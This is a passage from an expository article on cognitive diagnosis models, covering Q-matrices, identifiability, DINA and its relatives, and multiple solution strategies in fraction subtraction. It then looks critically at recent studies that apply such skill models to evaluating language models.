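The next check is to watch people solve the items. Akbay and colleagues gave 20 trial items to small groups of pupils, with between 12 and 20 pupils trying each item, and asked them to write down every operation and say what they were thinking. The experts compared the pupils' steps with their own predictions and agreed that every pupil who got an item right had used the skills listed for it. The sample was small and came from schools the researchers could easily reach, but it provides direct evidence of how pupils solve the items.

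Finally, the developer tests the draft against a larger set of answers. Items with identical rows should be easy or hard for the same people. In a 29-item test taken by 255 pupils, Akbay and colleagues found correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 in their example pairs. The four items that required only simplifying had much lower correlations, averaging about 0.30. This may be because the experts had created the simplifying skill by merging two of Tatsuoka's. Akbay and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including the wrong answers offered as options, and leave the question open.

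A poor fit can also reveal that a skill is missing from the table. None of de la Torre and Douglas's models could account for answers to 3/4 − 3/8, for which their table lists only basic subtraction. Only this item required pupils to find a common denominator, a skill the table omits. De la Torre and Douglas conclude that the developer should either add the skill or drop the item.

However, statistics alone rarely determine which skills belong on the list. R Documentation includes three different Q-matrices for the same 11 fraction items, two with three skills and one with five. Researchers have also tried to estimate the whole Q-matrix from the answers. Even when this works, it produces unnamed columns of ones and zeros, and someone still has to decide which skill each column represents, such as borrowing.

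### Skills that the test cannot tell apart

A correct Q-matrix can still belong to a test that cannot answer the certifier's question. Suppose that all pupils use the borrowing route and can already subtract and simplify, and that nobody slips or guesses. The certifier wants to know who can separate whole numbers from fractions and who can borrow. The test has two items, 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 and 7 3/5 − 4/5, and both require both skills:

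| Item | Separating | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 3/5 − 4/5 | 1 | 1 |

Pupils with both skills get both items right, and everyone else gets both wrong, whether they lack one skill or two. Even a thousand more items of the same kind would not show which skills the failing pupils lack.

The repair is to add an item that needs only one of the skills. The problem 3 4/5 − 1 2/5 requires separating but no borrowing:

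| Skills the pupil has | 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 | 7 3/5 − 4/5 | Added: 3 4/5 − 1 2/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Separating only | wrong | wrong | right |
| Borrowing only | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Both | right | right | right |

The test now identifies pupils who can only separate, but it still can't distinguish pupils who can only borrow from those who can do neither. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013) demonstrate this gap with an equally small table in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*. A teacher might ignore the gap on the grounds that nobody learns to borrow before learning to separate. Otherwise, the test needs an item for borrowing alone, such as completing 4 4/12 = 3 ?/12 with the whole number and the fraction printed in separate boxes.

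Statisticians call this property *identifiability*. A model is identifiable if only one set of values for its unknowns could have produced the pattern of answers that an unlimited number of test-takers would give. Real test-takers do slip and guess, and the model has to estimate how often, so it needs more from the test than the example suggests. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, work out the requirements for DINA, a basic model in which a solver needs every listed skill to have more than a guesser's chance. Building on earlier work by Xu and Zhang, they prove that the model is identifiable exactly when the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

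- Every skill has at least one item that requires it and nothing else.
- Every skill appears in at least three items.
- After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have the same column in the rows that remain.

With the boxed item added, the test above has four items and meets the first two conditions but not the third. When the certifier sets aside the item that needs only separating and the one that needs only borrowing, the remaining two each require both skills, so the columns match. Adding another item that needs only separating, such as 5 3/7 − 2 1/7, makes the columns differ, and the test then meets all three conditions.

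Gu and Xu simulated a ten-item test with one item for each of two skills and eight items that required both. Even with 100,000 test-takers, two different sets of estimates fitted the answers equally well. The guessing rates on the two single-skill items were both about 20 percent in one set, which was the true value, and 32 and 5 percent in the other. More data could not have fixed this, because the problem was the test's design.

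In a later paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, Gu and Xu (2018) prove that under DINA the same three conditions determine whether the answers can also reveal the Q-matrix itself, apart from the order of its columns. They also find that some tests that don't meet these conditions are nearly as good. For example, a test with two single-skill items for each of two skills lacks the required three items per skill, but its estimates are ambiguous only if having one skill makes a pupil no more or less likely to have the other.

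Tatsuoka's well-known 20-item fraction test also falls short. It covers eight skills, so a pupil could have any of 2⁸ = 256 combinations of them, but Zhang and colleagues report that the test can distinguish only 58 groups of these combinations. Gu and Xu (2018) point out in *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models* that only two items require borrowing between columns. Nearly every item requires subtracting numerators, so a pupil who cannot do that fails almost every item, and their answers reveal little about the other seven skills. The model's estimates of those skills then depend on its assumptions about pupils in general. Zhang and colleagues note that analyses of these data have often concluded that pupils who got every item wrong had most of the skills.

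Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical for many tests to include a single-skill item for every skill. They suggest grouping the combinations of skills that the test cannot distinguish and reporting results only by group. A certifier can work out these groups before anyone takes the test, because this requires only the Q-matrix. If a shortcut and a sound strategy fall into the same group, the test needs new items.

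### The effect of a wrong entry

A single wrong entry in the Q-matrix distorts the results in a predictable direction. Suppose an item requires separating and borrowing, but the Q-matrix lists only separating. Of 100 pupils who can separate, 60 can also borrow. Pupils with both skills get the item right 90 percent of the time, and the others guess correctly 20 percent of the time. That makes 54 + 8 = 62 right answers. Since all 100 pupils are counted as able to solve the item, the slip rate appears to be 38 percent when it is really 10 percent.

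Listing a skill that an item doesn't require makes the item's guessing rate look too high. Suppose the item requires only separating, but the table also lists borrowing. Of 100 pupils the table treats as unable to solve it, 40 can separate and get it right 90 percent of the time, while the other 60 guess and get it right 20 percent of the time. Together they give 36 + 12 = 48 right answers, so the guessing rate appears to be 48 percent instead of 20.

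Rupp and Templin (2008), in *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, found both effects in a simulation. Their test had four skills and used all 15 possible rows, from items that needed one skill to an item that needed all four. They changed one entry in each row and fitted the DINA model to the answers. Removing a required skill raised the item's estimated slip rate, and adding an unnecessary one raised its estimated guessing rate. The changes also removed some combinations of skills from the table, and the model misclassified test-takers with those combinations at a high rate. Because the harm was concentrated on particular kinds of solver, such an error could leave most pupils' results intact and still give the wrong verdict on the one system a certifier is examining.

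Overall measures can hide the problem. De la Torre and Douglas simulated pupils who could use either route, then analysed their answers as if borrowing were the only route. Many guessing rates came out too high, but the estimates of general ability correlated 0.70 with the true values, compared with 0.72 under the correct model. A certifier who looked only at general ability would hardly have noticed the error.

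Alagoz Ekici (2012), in *Posterior Predictive Model Checking for the Diagnostic Input Noisy and Gate Model*, tested ways of detecting such errors. A check on the whole model rejected the table only when at least 5 percent of the entries were wrong, which is about five entries in a table of 15 items and seven skills. Checks on individual items did better and helped to show which rows were wrong. A certifier should therefore re-examine the row of any item with a high slip or guessing rate. As the example of 2 − 1/3 showed, a high guessing rate can mean that the row lists too many skills or that solvers have another way to solve the item.

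### Whether the solver uses the listed skills

All of this assumes that the solver's steps match the skills in the table. Gierl and colleagues explicitly say that a pupil with the listed skills should get the items right if they also use the same approach.

For students there are good reasons to accept this, at least as a starting point. Schools teach the steps, and test developers can read the curriculum and listen to students at work. Teaching provides a further check, because if a student's errors come from a missing skill, lessons in that skill should remove them. *A Psychometrically Sound Cognitive Diagnostic Model* (1992) reports that diagnoses from Tatsuoka's method pointed to ways of correcting students' errors quickly and with little effort.

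The assumption still fails for some pupils. Of the 535 pupils in Tatsuoka's study, 275 came from a school that had never taught them to separate whole numbers from fractions. Quite a few pupils used both methods, separating when a problem needed no borrowing and converting when it did. Tatsuoka had worked out the expected patterns for each method but not for the mixture, so she left these pupils undiagnosed.

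For a neural network, the certifier has no curriculum to consult, and the training text may contain both routes, worked answers to the same problems, and methods that no school teaches. The network might turn 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 into decimals, subtract about 2.583 from 4.333 and answer 1.75, or it might simply remember the answer. Under a model built on the seven skills, either success would count as evidence that the network can borrow or convert, because the table lists no other explanations. The certifier also can't assume that a network learns skills in the same order as children. It might complete 4 4/12 = 3 ?/12 and still fail 3 4/5 − 1 2/5, so the test needs the item for borrowing alone, which a teacher might leave out.

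The certifier can test the assumption with the same checks that researchers use with students. If borrowing is a separate skill for the network, problems that require it should become harder together when the certifier makes only the borrowing harder. Extra training on borrowing alone should also remove errors from the items with a 1 in the borrowing column and leave other errors much as they were. Studying how the network groups the problems internally may suggest a different set of columns. For example, if its errors depend on the size of the denominators rather than on borrowing, the certifier needs a new list of skills before estimating which ones the network has.

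## Estimating skills from right and wrong answers

A pupil who can borrow may still get 7 3/5 − 4/5 wrong through carelessness, and one who cannot may get it right by luck. A *cognitive diagnosis model* (CDM) combines the answers to a whole test with the Q-matrix to estimate which skills the pupil has. One of the best-known CDMs is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that a pupil needs every skill the item requires, and the noise consists of careless mistakes and lucky answers.

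### Predicting answers from skills

*DINA Model and Parameter Estimation* (de la Torre, 2009) explains the model using the first five of the seven fraction skills. Each pupil has a *mastery profile*, a list with a 1 for each skill the pupil has and a 0 for each one the pupil lacks. With five skills, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. For example, the profile (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) describes a pupil who can subtract basic fractions, simplify, and separate whole numbers from fractions, but cannot borrow or convert a whole number to a fraction.

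The model compares this profile with the item's row in the Q-matrix. The row for 7 3/5 − 4/5 is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), so the item requires skills 1, 3 and 4. If *a*₁ is the pupil's entry for skill 1, and so on, an indicator *h* shows whether the pupil has everything the item requires:

*h* = *a*₁ × *a*₃ × *a*₄

For the pupil above, *h* = 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, because a single missing skill makes the whole product 0.

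If nobody made mistakes or got lucky, pupils with *h* = 1 would always be right and pupils with *h* = 0 would always be wrong. Real pupils are less predictable, so the model gives each item two error rates. The *slip parameter*, *s*, is the chance that a pupil with all the required skills gets the item wrong. The *guessing parameter*, *g*, is the chance that a pupil who lacks at least one of them gets it right. The probability of a right answer is then

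P(right) = (1 − *s*)ʰ × *g*¹⁻ʰ

which equals 1 − *s* when *h* = 1 and *g* when *h* = 0. For 7 3/5 − 4/5, de la Torre estimated a slip rate of 13 percent and a guessing rate of about 3 percent. A pupil with all three skills therefore has an 87 percent chance of getting it right, and every other pupil has a 3 percent chance, whether they lack one of the skills or all of them.

Nobody knows the pupils' profiles in advance, so a computer program must estimate the profiles and the error rates together. It starts with provisional error rates and uses them to calculate how probable each of the 32 profiles is for each pupil. From those probabilities it estimates, for each item, how many pupils have all the required skills and what proportion of them got the item wrong. That proportion becomes the item's new slip rate, and the proportion of right answers among the remaining pupils becomes its new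 guessing rate. The program repeats these steps until the rates stop changing.

De la Torre tried this on 100 simulated data sets, each with 2,000 test-takers and 30 items. He set every slip and guessing rate to 20 percent, and the estimates averaged 20 percent for every item, except for one slip rate that averaged 21 percent. But he generated the answers from the DINA model itself, with the correct Q-matrix, so the result shows that the program finds the right rates when the model is true, not that the model is true of real pupils.

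### Working back from the answers

Suppose that four items each require the same single skill, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guessing rate of 0.2. Before the test, the pupil is as likely to have the skill as to lack it. A pupil with the skill gets all four items right with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, and a pupil without it does so with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. If the pupil gets all four right, the probability of mastery is

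0.6561 / (0.6561 + 0.0016) ≈ 0.998

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Each right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each wrong answer divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8.

| Right answers out of four | Odds of mastery | Probability of mastery |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 410 to 1 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 11.4 to 1 | 0.919 |
| 2 | 0.32 to 1 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.009 to 1 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0.0002 to 1 | 0.0002 |

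The 0.998 figure does not depend much on the starting odds. If only one pupil in ten had the skill beforehand, four right answers would still raise the probability to 0.979. The guessing rate matters somewhat more, since raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 would lower the result to 0.962.

The most important assumption is that a pupil who lacks the skill can only guess, with an independent 20 percent chance of getting each item right. The calculation leaves out pupils who lack the skill but have another method that gets all four items right. If Benny had taken a test of four decimal multiplications, and the Q-matrix had listed only the skill "understands decimals", his estimated probability of mastery would have been 0.998.

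With several skills, the program makes the same comparison for every profile. Suppose a pupil can already subtract basic fractions, and the teacher wants to know about separating and borrowing. The pupil gets 3 4/5 − 1 2/5 right, which requires separating, and 7 3/5 − 4/5 wrong, which requires both skills. With the same error rates as before, and all four profiles equally likely at the start, the results are as follows:

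| Profile | Chance of these two answers | Probability of the profile afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Separating only | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Borrowing only | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Both skills | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.08 |

Adding the rows that include each skill gives a probability of 0.72 that the pupil can separate and 0.22 that the pupil can borrow. Two items are too few for a firm conclusion about either skill.

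In practice the starting probabilities are rarely equal, because pupils who have one skill are more likely to have others. De la Torre and Douglas therefore assume that each pupil has a general ability, and that the chance of having each skill rises with it. In de la Torre's version, this assumption also reduces the number of values needed to describe how common the 32 profiles are from 31 to six. However, a pupil's estimated profile then depends partly on which profiles are common among the other pupils, especially when the pupil has answered few items. A certifier who uses such an estimate should therefore know who the other test-takers were.

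### Relaxing the all-or-nothing rule

DINA treats a pupil who has almost all the required skills the same as one who has none. Liao (2020), in *Modeling Multiple Problem-Solving Strategies and Strategy Shift in Cognitive Diagnosis for Growth*, considers this assumption unlikely to hold in practice. She makes the same criticism of DINO, a related model that replaces "and" with "or". Under DINO, a pupil with any one of the listed skills should succeed unless they slip. That could suit a vocabulary question that a reader can answer by knowing the word or working out its meaning from the sentence. It does not suit fraction subtraction, where being able to simplify is little use to a pupil who cannot subtract.

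The G-DINA model, a generalisation of DINA, gives each combination of the required skills its own chance of success. For an item that requires separating (*a*₃) and borrowing (*a*₄), the formula is

P(right) = *d*₀ + *d*₃*a*₃ + *d*₄*a*₄ + *d*₃₄*a*₃*a*₄

Here *d*₀ is the chance of success with neither skill, *d*₃ and *d*₄ are the amounts each skill adds alone, and *d*₃₄ is the extra amount from having both. If *d*₃ and *d*₄ are zero, the formula reduces to DINA. The table compares the three models, using invented numbers for G-DINA.

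| Skills the pupil has | DINA | DINO | G-DINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Separating only | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Borrowing only | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

G-DINA needs more data than DINA because it has more parameters to estimate. For an item that requires four skills, G-DINA estimates 2⁴ = 16 probabilities of success, while DINA estimates only two error rates. A common approach is to fit G-DINA first and then test, item by item, whether a simpler model fits as well.

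Another relative, NIDA, keeps the "and" but attaches the error rates to skills instead of items. It assumes, for instance, that a slip in borrowing is equally likely in every problem that involves borrowing. De la Torre and Douglas simulated answers from NIDA and analysed them with both NIDA and DINA. NIDA classified 94 to 96 percent of pupils correctly on each skill, and DINA, although it was the wrong model, 93 to 95 percent. A model can therefore identify skills accurately even if its account of how pupils make mistakes is wrong, so a certifier should not treat accurate classification as evidence for that account.

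### Allowing more than one strategy

All these models use one Q-matrix and so assume one strategy per item. The multiple-strategy DINA model of de la Torre and Douglas has a separate Q-matrix for each strategy. For 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, the model calculates one indicator for each route:

*h*(borrowing) = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₃ × *a*₄

*h*(converting) = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₆

It then takes the larger of the two as *h* and applies the same formula as before. A pupil who can subtract, simplify and convert mixed numbers, but cannot borrow, has indicators of 0 and 1, so *h* is 1 and the model predicts that the pupil will succeed.

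The model also lets pupils change strategy from item to item. De la Torre and Douglas point out that this agrees with psychological research in which people keep several strategies and choose among them according to the situation. However, the model assumes that pupils can always find a strategy they are able to carry out, and that slips and lucky guesses are equally likely whichever strategy they use. Some of the same research contradicts the second assumption, because children made more errors with some addition and subtraction strategies than with others.

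Adding strategies can also make skills harder to tell apart, because a right answer then has more possible explanations. De la Torre and Douglas illustrate this with a test of five skills and two strategies. Even without slips or guesses, the test could sort the 32 possible skill profiles into only 16 groups. When they assigned the second strategy's skill requirements to different items, the number of groups rose to 23.

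A strategy in this model consists only of the skills the solver needs, not the order in which they use them or how they decide when to use them. De la Torre and Douglas acknowledge that two methods may use the same skills differently. Benny's mistaken rule used the same skills as the textbook rule in a different way, so a Q-matrix that listed only whole-number arithmetic and counting decimal places would not distinguish the two.

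### The fraction-subtraction study

De la Torre and Douglas compared three models on 2,144 sets of answers to 15 fraction problems: NIDA, DINA with only the borrowing route, and DINA with both routes. One measure was BIC, which combines how poorly a model fits the answers with a penalty for each number it estimates, so a lower BIC is better. They also compared the proportion of pupils who got each problem right with the proportion each model predicted.

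| Model | BIC | Largest error in the predicted proportion of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| NIDA | 42,677 | 17 percentage points |
| DINA, borrowing route only | 41,873 | 1 percentage point |
| DINA, either route | 41,889 | 1 percentage point |

NIDA clearly fails, with errors of more than five percentage points on over half the items. Figures that de la Torre and Douglas report imply that the two DINA models fitted the answers almost equally well before BIC's penalty for extra parameters. They call the gap of about 15 points in BIC strong evidence for the single-route model, but nearly all of it comes from the penalty for the multiple-strategy model's two extra parameters, one for each added skill. This is a reason to prefer the simpler model as a summary of the data, but it is not evidence that pupils used only the borrowing route.

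About half of Tatsuoka's pupils came from the school that did not teach separating, the first step in borrowing, so many pupils probably did not use the borrowing method. A model that contained only that method still predicted the answers about as well as one that contained both methods. Pupils who are good at fractions tend to get the same problems right whichever method they learned, so a model can fit their answers well while describing a method that many of them did not use.

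The exception was item 10, 2 − 1/3, whose guessing rate fell from 17 to 6 percent with the second route while its slip rate stayed at 7 percent. The Q-matrices may explain why. On every other item that required borrowing, the second route required pupils to convert a mixed number to a fraction, and by the model's estimate fewer than half of them could do this. For 2 − 1/3, a pupil only had to turn 2 into 6/3, subtract to get 5/3 and simplify. More of the pupils who could not borrow may therefore have been able to solve this item than the other borrowing items.

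The two guessing rates also give a rough idea of how many pupils this would involve. Suppose that a proportion *w* of the pupils whom the single-route model considers unable to solve the item can solve it another way. They succeed 93 percent of the time, and the rest guess correctly 6 percent of the time. For the overall rate to be 17 percent,

0.93*w* + 0.06(1 − *w*) = 0.17

which gives *w* ≈ 0.13, or about one pupil in eight. This is only an approximation, because the two models do not classify exactly the same pupils as unable to solve the item. Nor does it rule out the possibility that the borrowing row lists an unnecessary skill.

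### High guessing as a clue

In the simulation where de la Torre and Douglas left out one of two strategies, the single-strategy model estimated many guessing rates above their true value of 20 percent. It treated right answers as guesses when they came from people who had the skills for the omitted strategy but not for the listed one.

They also tried the reverse, creating answers with one strategy and analysing them with two. Most of the estimates stayed close to the true values, but a few slip rates came out too high. The model had wrongly estimated that some test-takers had certain skills, so it counted their wrong answers as slips. Adding every conceivable strategy to be safe can therefore make some estimates less accurate.

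The name "guessing parameter" is misleading because, as De la Torre notes, the parameter covers every right answer the listed skills do not explain, including those from solvers who systematically use another strategy. On a multiple-choice item with four options, a guessing rate of 25 percent may be due to luck alone, but luck should rarely help when solvers have to write the answer themselves. On the open-answer problem 4 1/3 − 1 5/3, for instance, the estimated guessing rate was only 1 percent. A high guessing rate on an open-answer item is therefore a reason to look for a strategy missing from the Q-matrix.

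Two other items in the fraction data deserve such a search. The item 3 1/2 − 2 3/2 had a guessing rate of 21 percent whether or not the model allowed the second route. A pupil who notices that 2 3/2 equals 3 1/2 can answer 0 without borrowing or converting both numbers to improper fractions, a method that neither Q-matrix lists. The item 3 7/8 − 2 had an estimated guessing rate of 23 or 30 percent, depending on how de la Torre modelled the relations between skills. Its Q-matrix row requires only separating whole numbers from fractions. Perhaps some pupils subtracted 2 from 3 and copied the 7/8, but could not separate the parts in harder problems. Only the pupils' written work or an interview could confirm either guess.

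A high slip rate can also be a clue, usually that the Q-matrix is missing a skill. On 3/4 − 3/8, pupils who supposedly had the one listed skill still failed 28 percent of the time, and almost nobody else succeeded. This item also requires finding a common denominator, which the Q-matrix leaves out.

However, solvers may be using shortcuts even when an item's guessing rate is low. The rate rises only when some solvers do well on the item despite doing poorly on others that require the same skills. If a shortcut works on every item that tests a skill, the model will classify solvers who use it as having the skill, and their right answers will not raise the guessing rate. A certifier can detect such a shortcut only with items on which it fails.

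### Estimating which strategy a solver used

The multiple-strategy DINA model estimates which strategies a pupil has the skills to carry out. To estimate which one the pupil used, statisticians use *mixture models*, which divide pupils into groups that each favour a different strategy. De la Torre and Douglas describe a version, based on work by Robert Mislevy, in which each strategy has its own slip and guessing rates. The model can then use differences in error patterns to estimate each pupil's group. Unlike the multiple-strategy model, this version assumes that pupils use one strategy throughout the test. De la Torre and Douglas did not fit it to the fraction data because they had not established whether the answers could determine all its unknowns.

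Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Multiple Strategic Problem Solving Behaviors in Educational Psychology Research*, later fitted a mixture model of this kind to fraction answers from 528 students. They compared models using DIC, another measure that penalises complexity, where lower is better. Plain DINA scored 5,941, the mixture model 6,652 and the multiple-strategy model 7,306. The mixture model still assigned 432 students to the borrowing strategy and 96 to the converting strategy.

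Those assignments are weak evidence of what the students did. The model that produced them fitted the data worse than one without a second strategy, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues did not check them against the students' written work. The assignments also fit poorly with the teaching in Tatsuoka's schools. If the 528 students are mostly the ones she studied, far more than a fifth of them should have favoured converting.

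More recent models make fewer assumptions about how solvers choose between strategies. *Cognitive diagnosis models for multiple strategies* (2019) presents a general model in which a strategy can require all its skills, require any one of them, or become more likely to succeed with each additional skill. The model also allows for different ways of choosing a strategy, such as always using the one most likely to work or using each in proportion to its chance of working. In simulations, it estimated its unknown values adequately and was robust to some kinds of wrong assumption.

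Liao separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. A pupil who tries to borrow without knowing how needs practice in borrowing, while one who knows how but does not think of it needs help recognising when to use it. Her model estimates strategy choice and skills separately, and lets pupils change strategy between tests but not within one. To keep the model manageable, she assumes that pupils' choice of strategy does not depend on their skills. She calls this a strong assumption, and it would often be false, since people tend to avoid methods they cannot carry out.

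Better models cannot fully solve the problem, because right and wrong answers contain little information about which strategy produced them. If a pupil does well and has the skills for only one of the listed strategies, the model can infer that the pupil probably used that one, as long as the list is complete. If the pupil has the skills for both, the model can distinguish the strategies only if one causes more errors than the other on particular items. For example, a pupil who can both borrow and convert will usually get 1 3/4 for 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 with either strategy, so the answer doesn't show which one the pupil used.

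## Applying skill models to language models

Since 2025, several research groups have applied cognitive diagnosis models and their close relatives (*skill models*) to language models instead of pupils. *From Scores to Skills*, by Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), tests 30 language models on questions based on China's accountancy examination, using a method called FinCDM. *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, by Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses questions written for Chinese medical students. Two studies cover mathematics: *Beyond Scores*, by Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), and *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, by Liu, Xu and Gu (2026). The largest study, *SkillEval*, by Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), pools five public tests, or benchmarks, that range from competition mathematics to following instructions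 about the length of an answer.

| Study | Language models | Test items | Skills | Source of the Q-matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | Experts |
| Zheng and colleagues | 41 | 2,809 | 22 | Experts |
| Zhang, Gong and colleagues | 41 | Three mathematics benchmarks | 35 | A language model, with expert review |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | Grouping by text, revised to fit the answers |
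| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | A language model, then grouping by text |

Most of these language models are much weaker than the best current ones. Liu and colleagues used the hardest level of MATH, a public collection of competition problems, and the average success rate was 26 percent. The best current systems solve nearly all of these problems, and a record with hardly any mistakes provides little information for fitting a skill model. A certifier would need harder problems but would face the same methodological difficulties.

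### Generating the Q-matrix automatically

Experts can write the Q-matrix for a small test. For their accountancy test, Kuang and colleagues had an associate professor and two students write three questions on each of 70 concepts and check one another's labels. At larger scale, this handwork is the main barrier to using skill models, according to *Curriculum Brain* (2026). SkillEval replaces it with four steps:

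1. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reads each question and lists two to four skills that it requires. The instructions ask for specific phrases, such as factoring higher-degree polynomials, and forbid general ones, such as problem solving. This step produced 13,276 different phrases.
2. A second program turns each phrase into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
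3. A clustering program merges similar phrases until 100 groups remain. Each group becomes a skill.
4. An item gets a 1 for every group that contains one of its phrases. The average item ends up with 1.5 skills.

Liu and colleagues embed each problem with its worked solution, sort the problems into 28 groups, and have Google's Gemini 3 Pro name the skill behind each group, so every problem starts with exactly one skill. Their program then fits the DINA model while revising the Q-matrix. Each entry in the matrix starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, but the program can change it if the language models' answers fit better without it.

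Some of the revisions make sense. For a problem that asks for the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9, the program added "solve equations" to the original skill, "range of functions", and the worked solution does require solving equations. But the program also attached "game theory with integers" to a problem about adding the odd numbers between 500 and 700, which Liu and colleagues admit is noise. Such errors are unsurprising, because the starting odds have little influence compared with 2,765 sets of answers. A change that makes each answer 0.08 percent more probable on average is enough to cancel those odds, since 1.0008²⁷⁶⁵ ≈ 9.

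To test automatic labels, Arda and colleagues showed three engineering graduates 780 pairs of a question and a skill, and asked whether answering the question required the skill. The majority accepted 652 pairs, or 84 percent. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) checked 400 automatically labelled school mathematics questions and found that 317, or 79 percent, were labelled correctly. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) describes an experiment in which skills listed by a language model predicted answers less accurately than skills listed by experts.

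If the sample of 780 is typical, about 2,000 of the roughly 14,000 1s in SkillEval's table are wrong. The graduates checked whether each question needed the skills listed for it, but not whether any needed skills were missing, which is the error that inflates slip rates.

In another SkillEval check, Arda and colleagues generated skill lists twice for 2,470 questions with a reference solution, once from the question alone and once with the solution attached. The two lists shared 37 percent of their words, compared with 73 percent for two lists made from the question alone. When a second language model compared their quality, neither kind of list came out clearly better overall. So the listed skills depend heavily on which solution the labeller has in mind, just as 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 needs one row for borrowing and another for converting. Nobody knows whether the language models that took the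 test used either solution.

### What the profiles predict

One argument for skill models is that their estimates can be stable. SkillEval uses a neural network skill model that gives each language model a mastery between 0 and 1 for every skill. Arda and colleagues trained it five times from different random starting points, and each skill's estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. They compared it with IRTNet, which describes each language model by several hundred unnamed abilities. IRTNet's estimates had almost no correlation between runs, and at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated one run's results to match another's. SkillEval is more stable because its fixed Q-matrix determines what each number refers to. A different Q-matrix might still give different profiles, and Arda and colleagues leave tests that vary both the prompt and the clustering method to later work.

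Using named skills makes predictions slightly less accurate on unseen items. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 50 percent. SkillEval scored 72.2 percent and IRTNet between 75.0 and 75.4, because IRTNet can use all its abilities on every item, while SkillEval can use only the skills in the item's row. SkillEval was better at predicting a language model's score on a whole benchmark. On MATH, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the real scores, compared with 0.85 for IRTNet. Using SkillEval to choose one of the 3,811 language models for each new question gave the right answer 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for the strongest single model.

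These results are for new questions from benchmarks that SkillEval was trained on. Arda and colleagues also trained it without two of the five benchmarks. One of the two was IFEval, which tests whether language models follow instructions such as word limits. On IFEval, SkillEval's choices were right 41.0 percent of the time, compared with 43.7 percent for random choices.

A skill model can also reach a good AUC with little information about the individual language model. In another experiment, Arda and colleagues used SkillEval to profile 200 language models that it had not seen in training. Before it had any of their answers, it gave all 200 the same average profile and reached an AUC of 68 percent. With 7,618 answers from each, it reached 69 percent. Nearly all of its success at this task came from differences in how hard the questions are for language models in general.

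The same doubt applies to *Beyond Scores*, in which Zhang, Gong and colleagues report AUCs of 80 to 89 percent on unseen mathematics questions, and 77 to 86 percent when the questions came from a different benchmark. The rival methods scored 50 percent because they used only a language model's overall ability. With no information about the new questions, they predicted the same chance of success on every one, and identical predictions always give an AUC of 50 percent. A fairer comparison would include a method that at least accounts for which topics are generally hard for language models.

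### Why a profile is a finer score

In the study by Liu and colleagues, a language model's average mastery across the 28 skills had a rank correlation of 0.96 with its plain accuracy. This is reassuring for anyone worried that the estimates are wildly off. But it also means that two profiles differ mostly in overall strength, which the certifier already knew from the overall score.

Arda and colleagues tested whether the estimated mastery of each skill helped to predict accuracy on new items after accounting for simpler scores. The remaining correlation was 0.35 after accounting for overall accuracy, although randomly reassigning items to skills within each benchmark still gave 0.22. The correlation fell to 0.135 after accounting for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, and to 0.021 after accounting for accuracy on each of the benchmarks' 38 subtasks. The subtask accuracies therefore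 contained almost all the information that the mastery estimates gave about accuracy on new items.

Better statistics might raise that last figure, but the profile would still be a kind of score. A skill model receives a table of right and wrong answers and a Q-matrix based on the text of the questions, and neither contains information about how the language model reached its answers.

One MATH problem is to find the value of *i*⁵ + *i*⁻²⁵ + *i*⁴⁵, where *i* is the square root of −1. A solver who knows that the powers of *i* repeat every four steps can reduce this to *i* − *i* + *i* = *i*. Another solver might remember the published answer. Both get credit for "nonlinear root and complex numbers" because the question has that label.

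The closest these studies come to evidence about process is a comparison of how skills combine. On a puzzle about people trading books, Arda and colleagues found that language models that had mastered both listed skills, tracking events and tracking objects, succeeded 74 percent of the time. Models with only one succeeded 22 or 33 percent of the time, depending on which skill they had, and those with neither succeeded 10 percent of the time. This pattern would appear if the puzzle needs both skills, but also if stronger models did better on everything. It also describes a group of models, so it doesn't show that any individual model solved the puzzle by tracking events or objects.

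The certifier can still use a finer score if its statistical assumptions hold. Those assumptions come from work with pupils, and all of them are harder to meet with language models.

### Test-takers who are related

Skill models treat test-takers as independent draws from a population, but most downloadable language models are not independent. Developers make them by *fine-tuning* an existing base model, which means training it further, and a fine-tuned model is likely to keep many of its base model's gaps. A collection of thousands of models may come from a few dozen base models.

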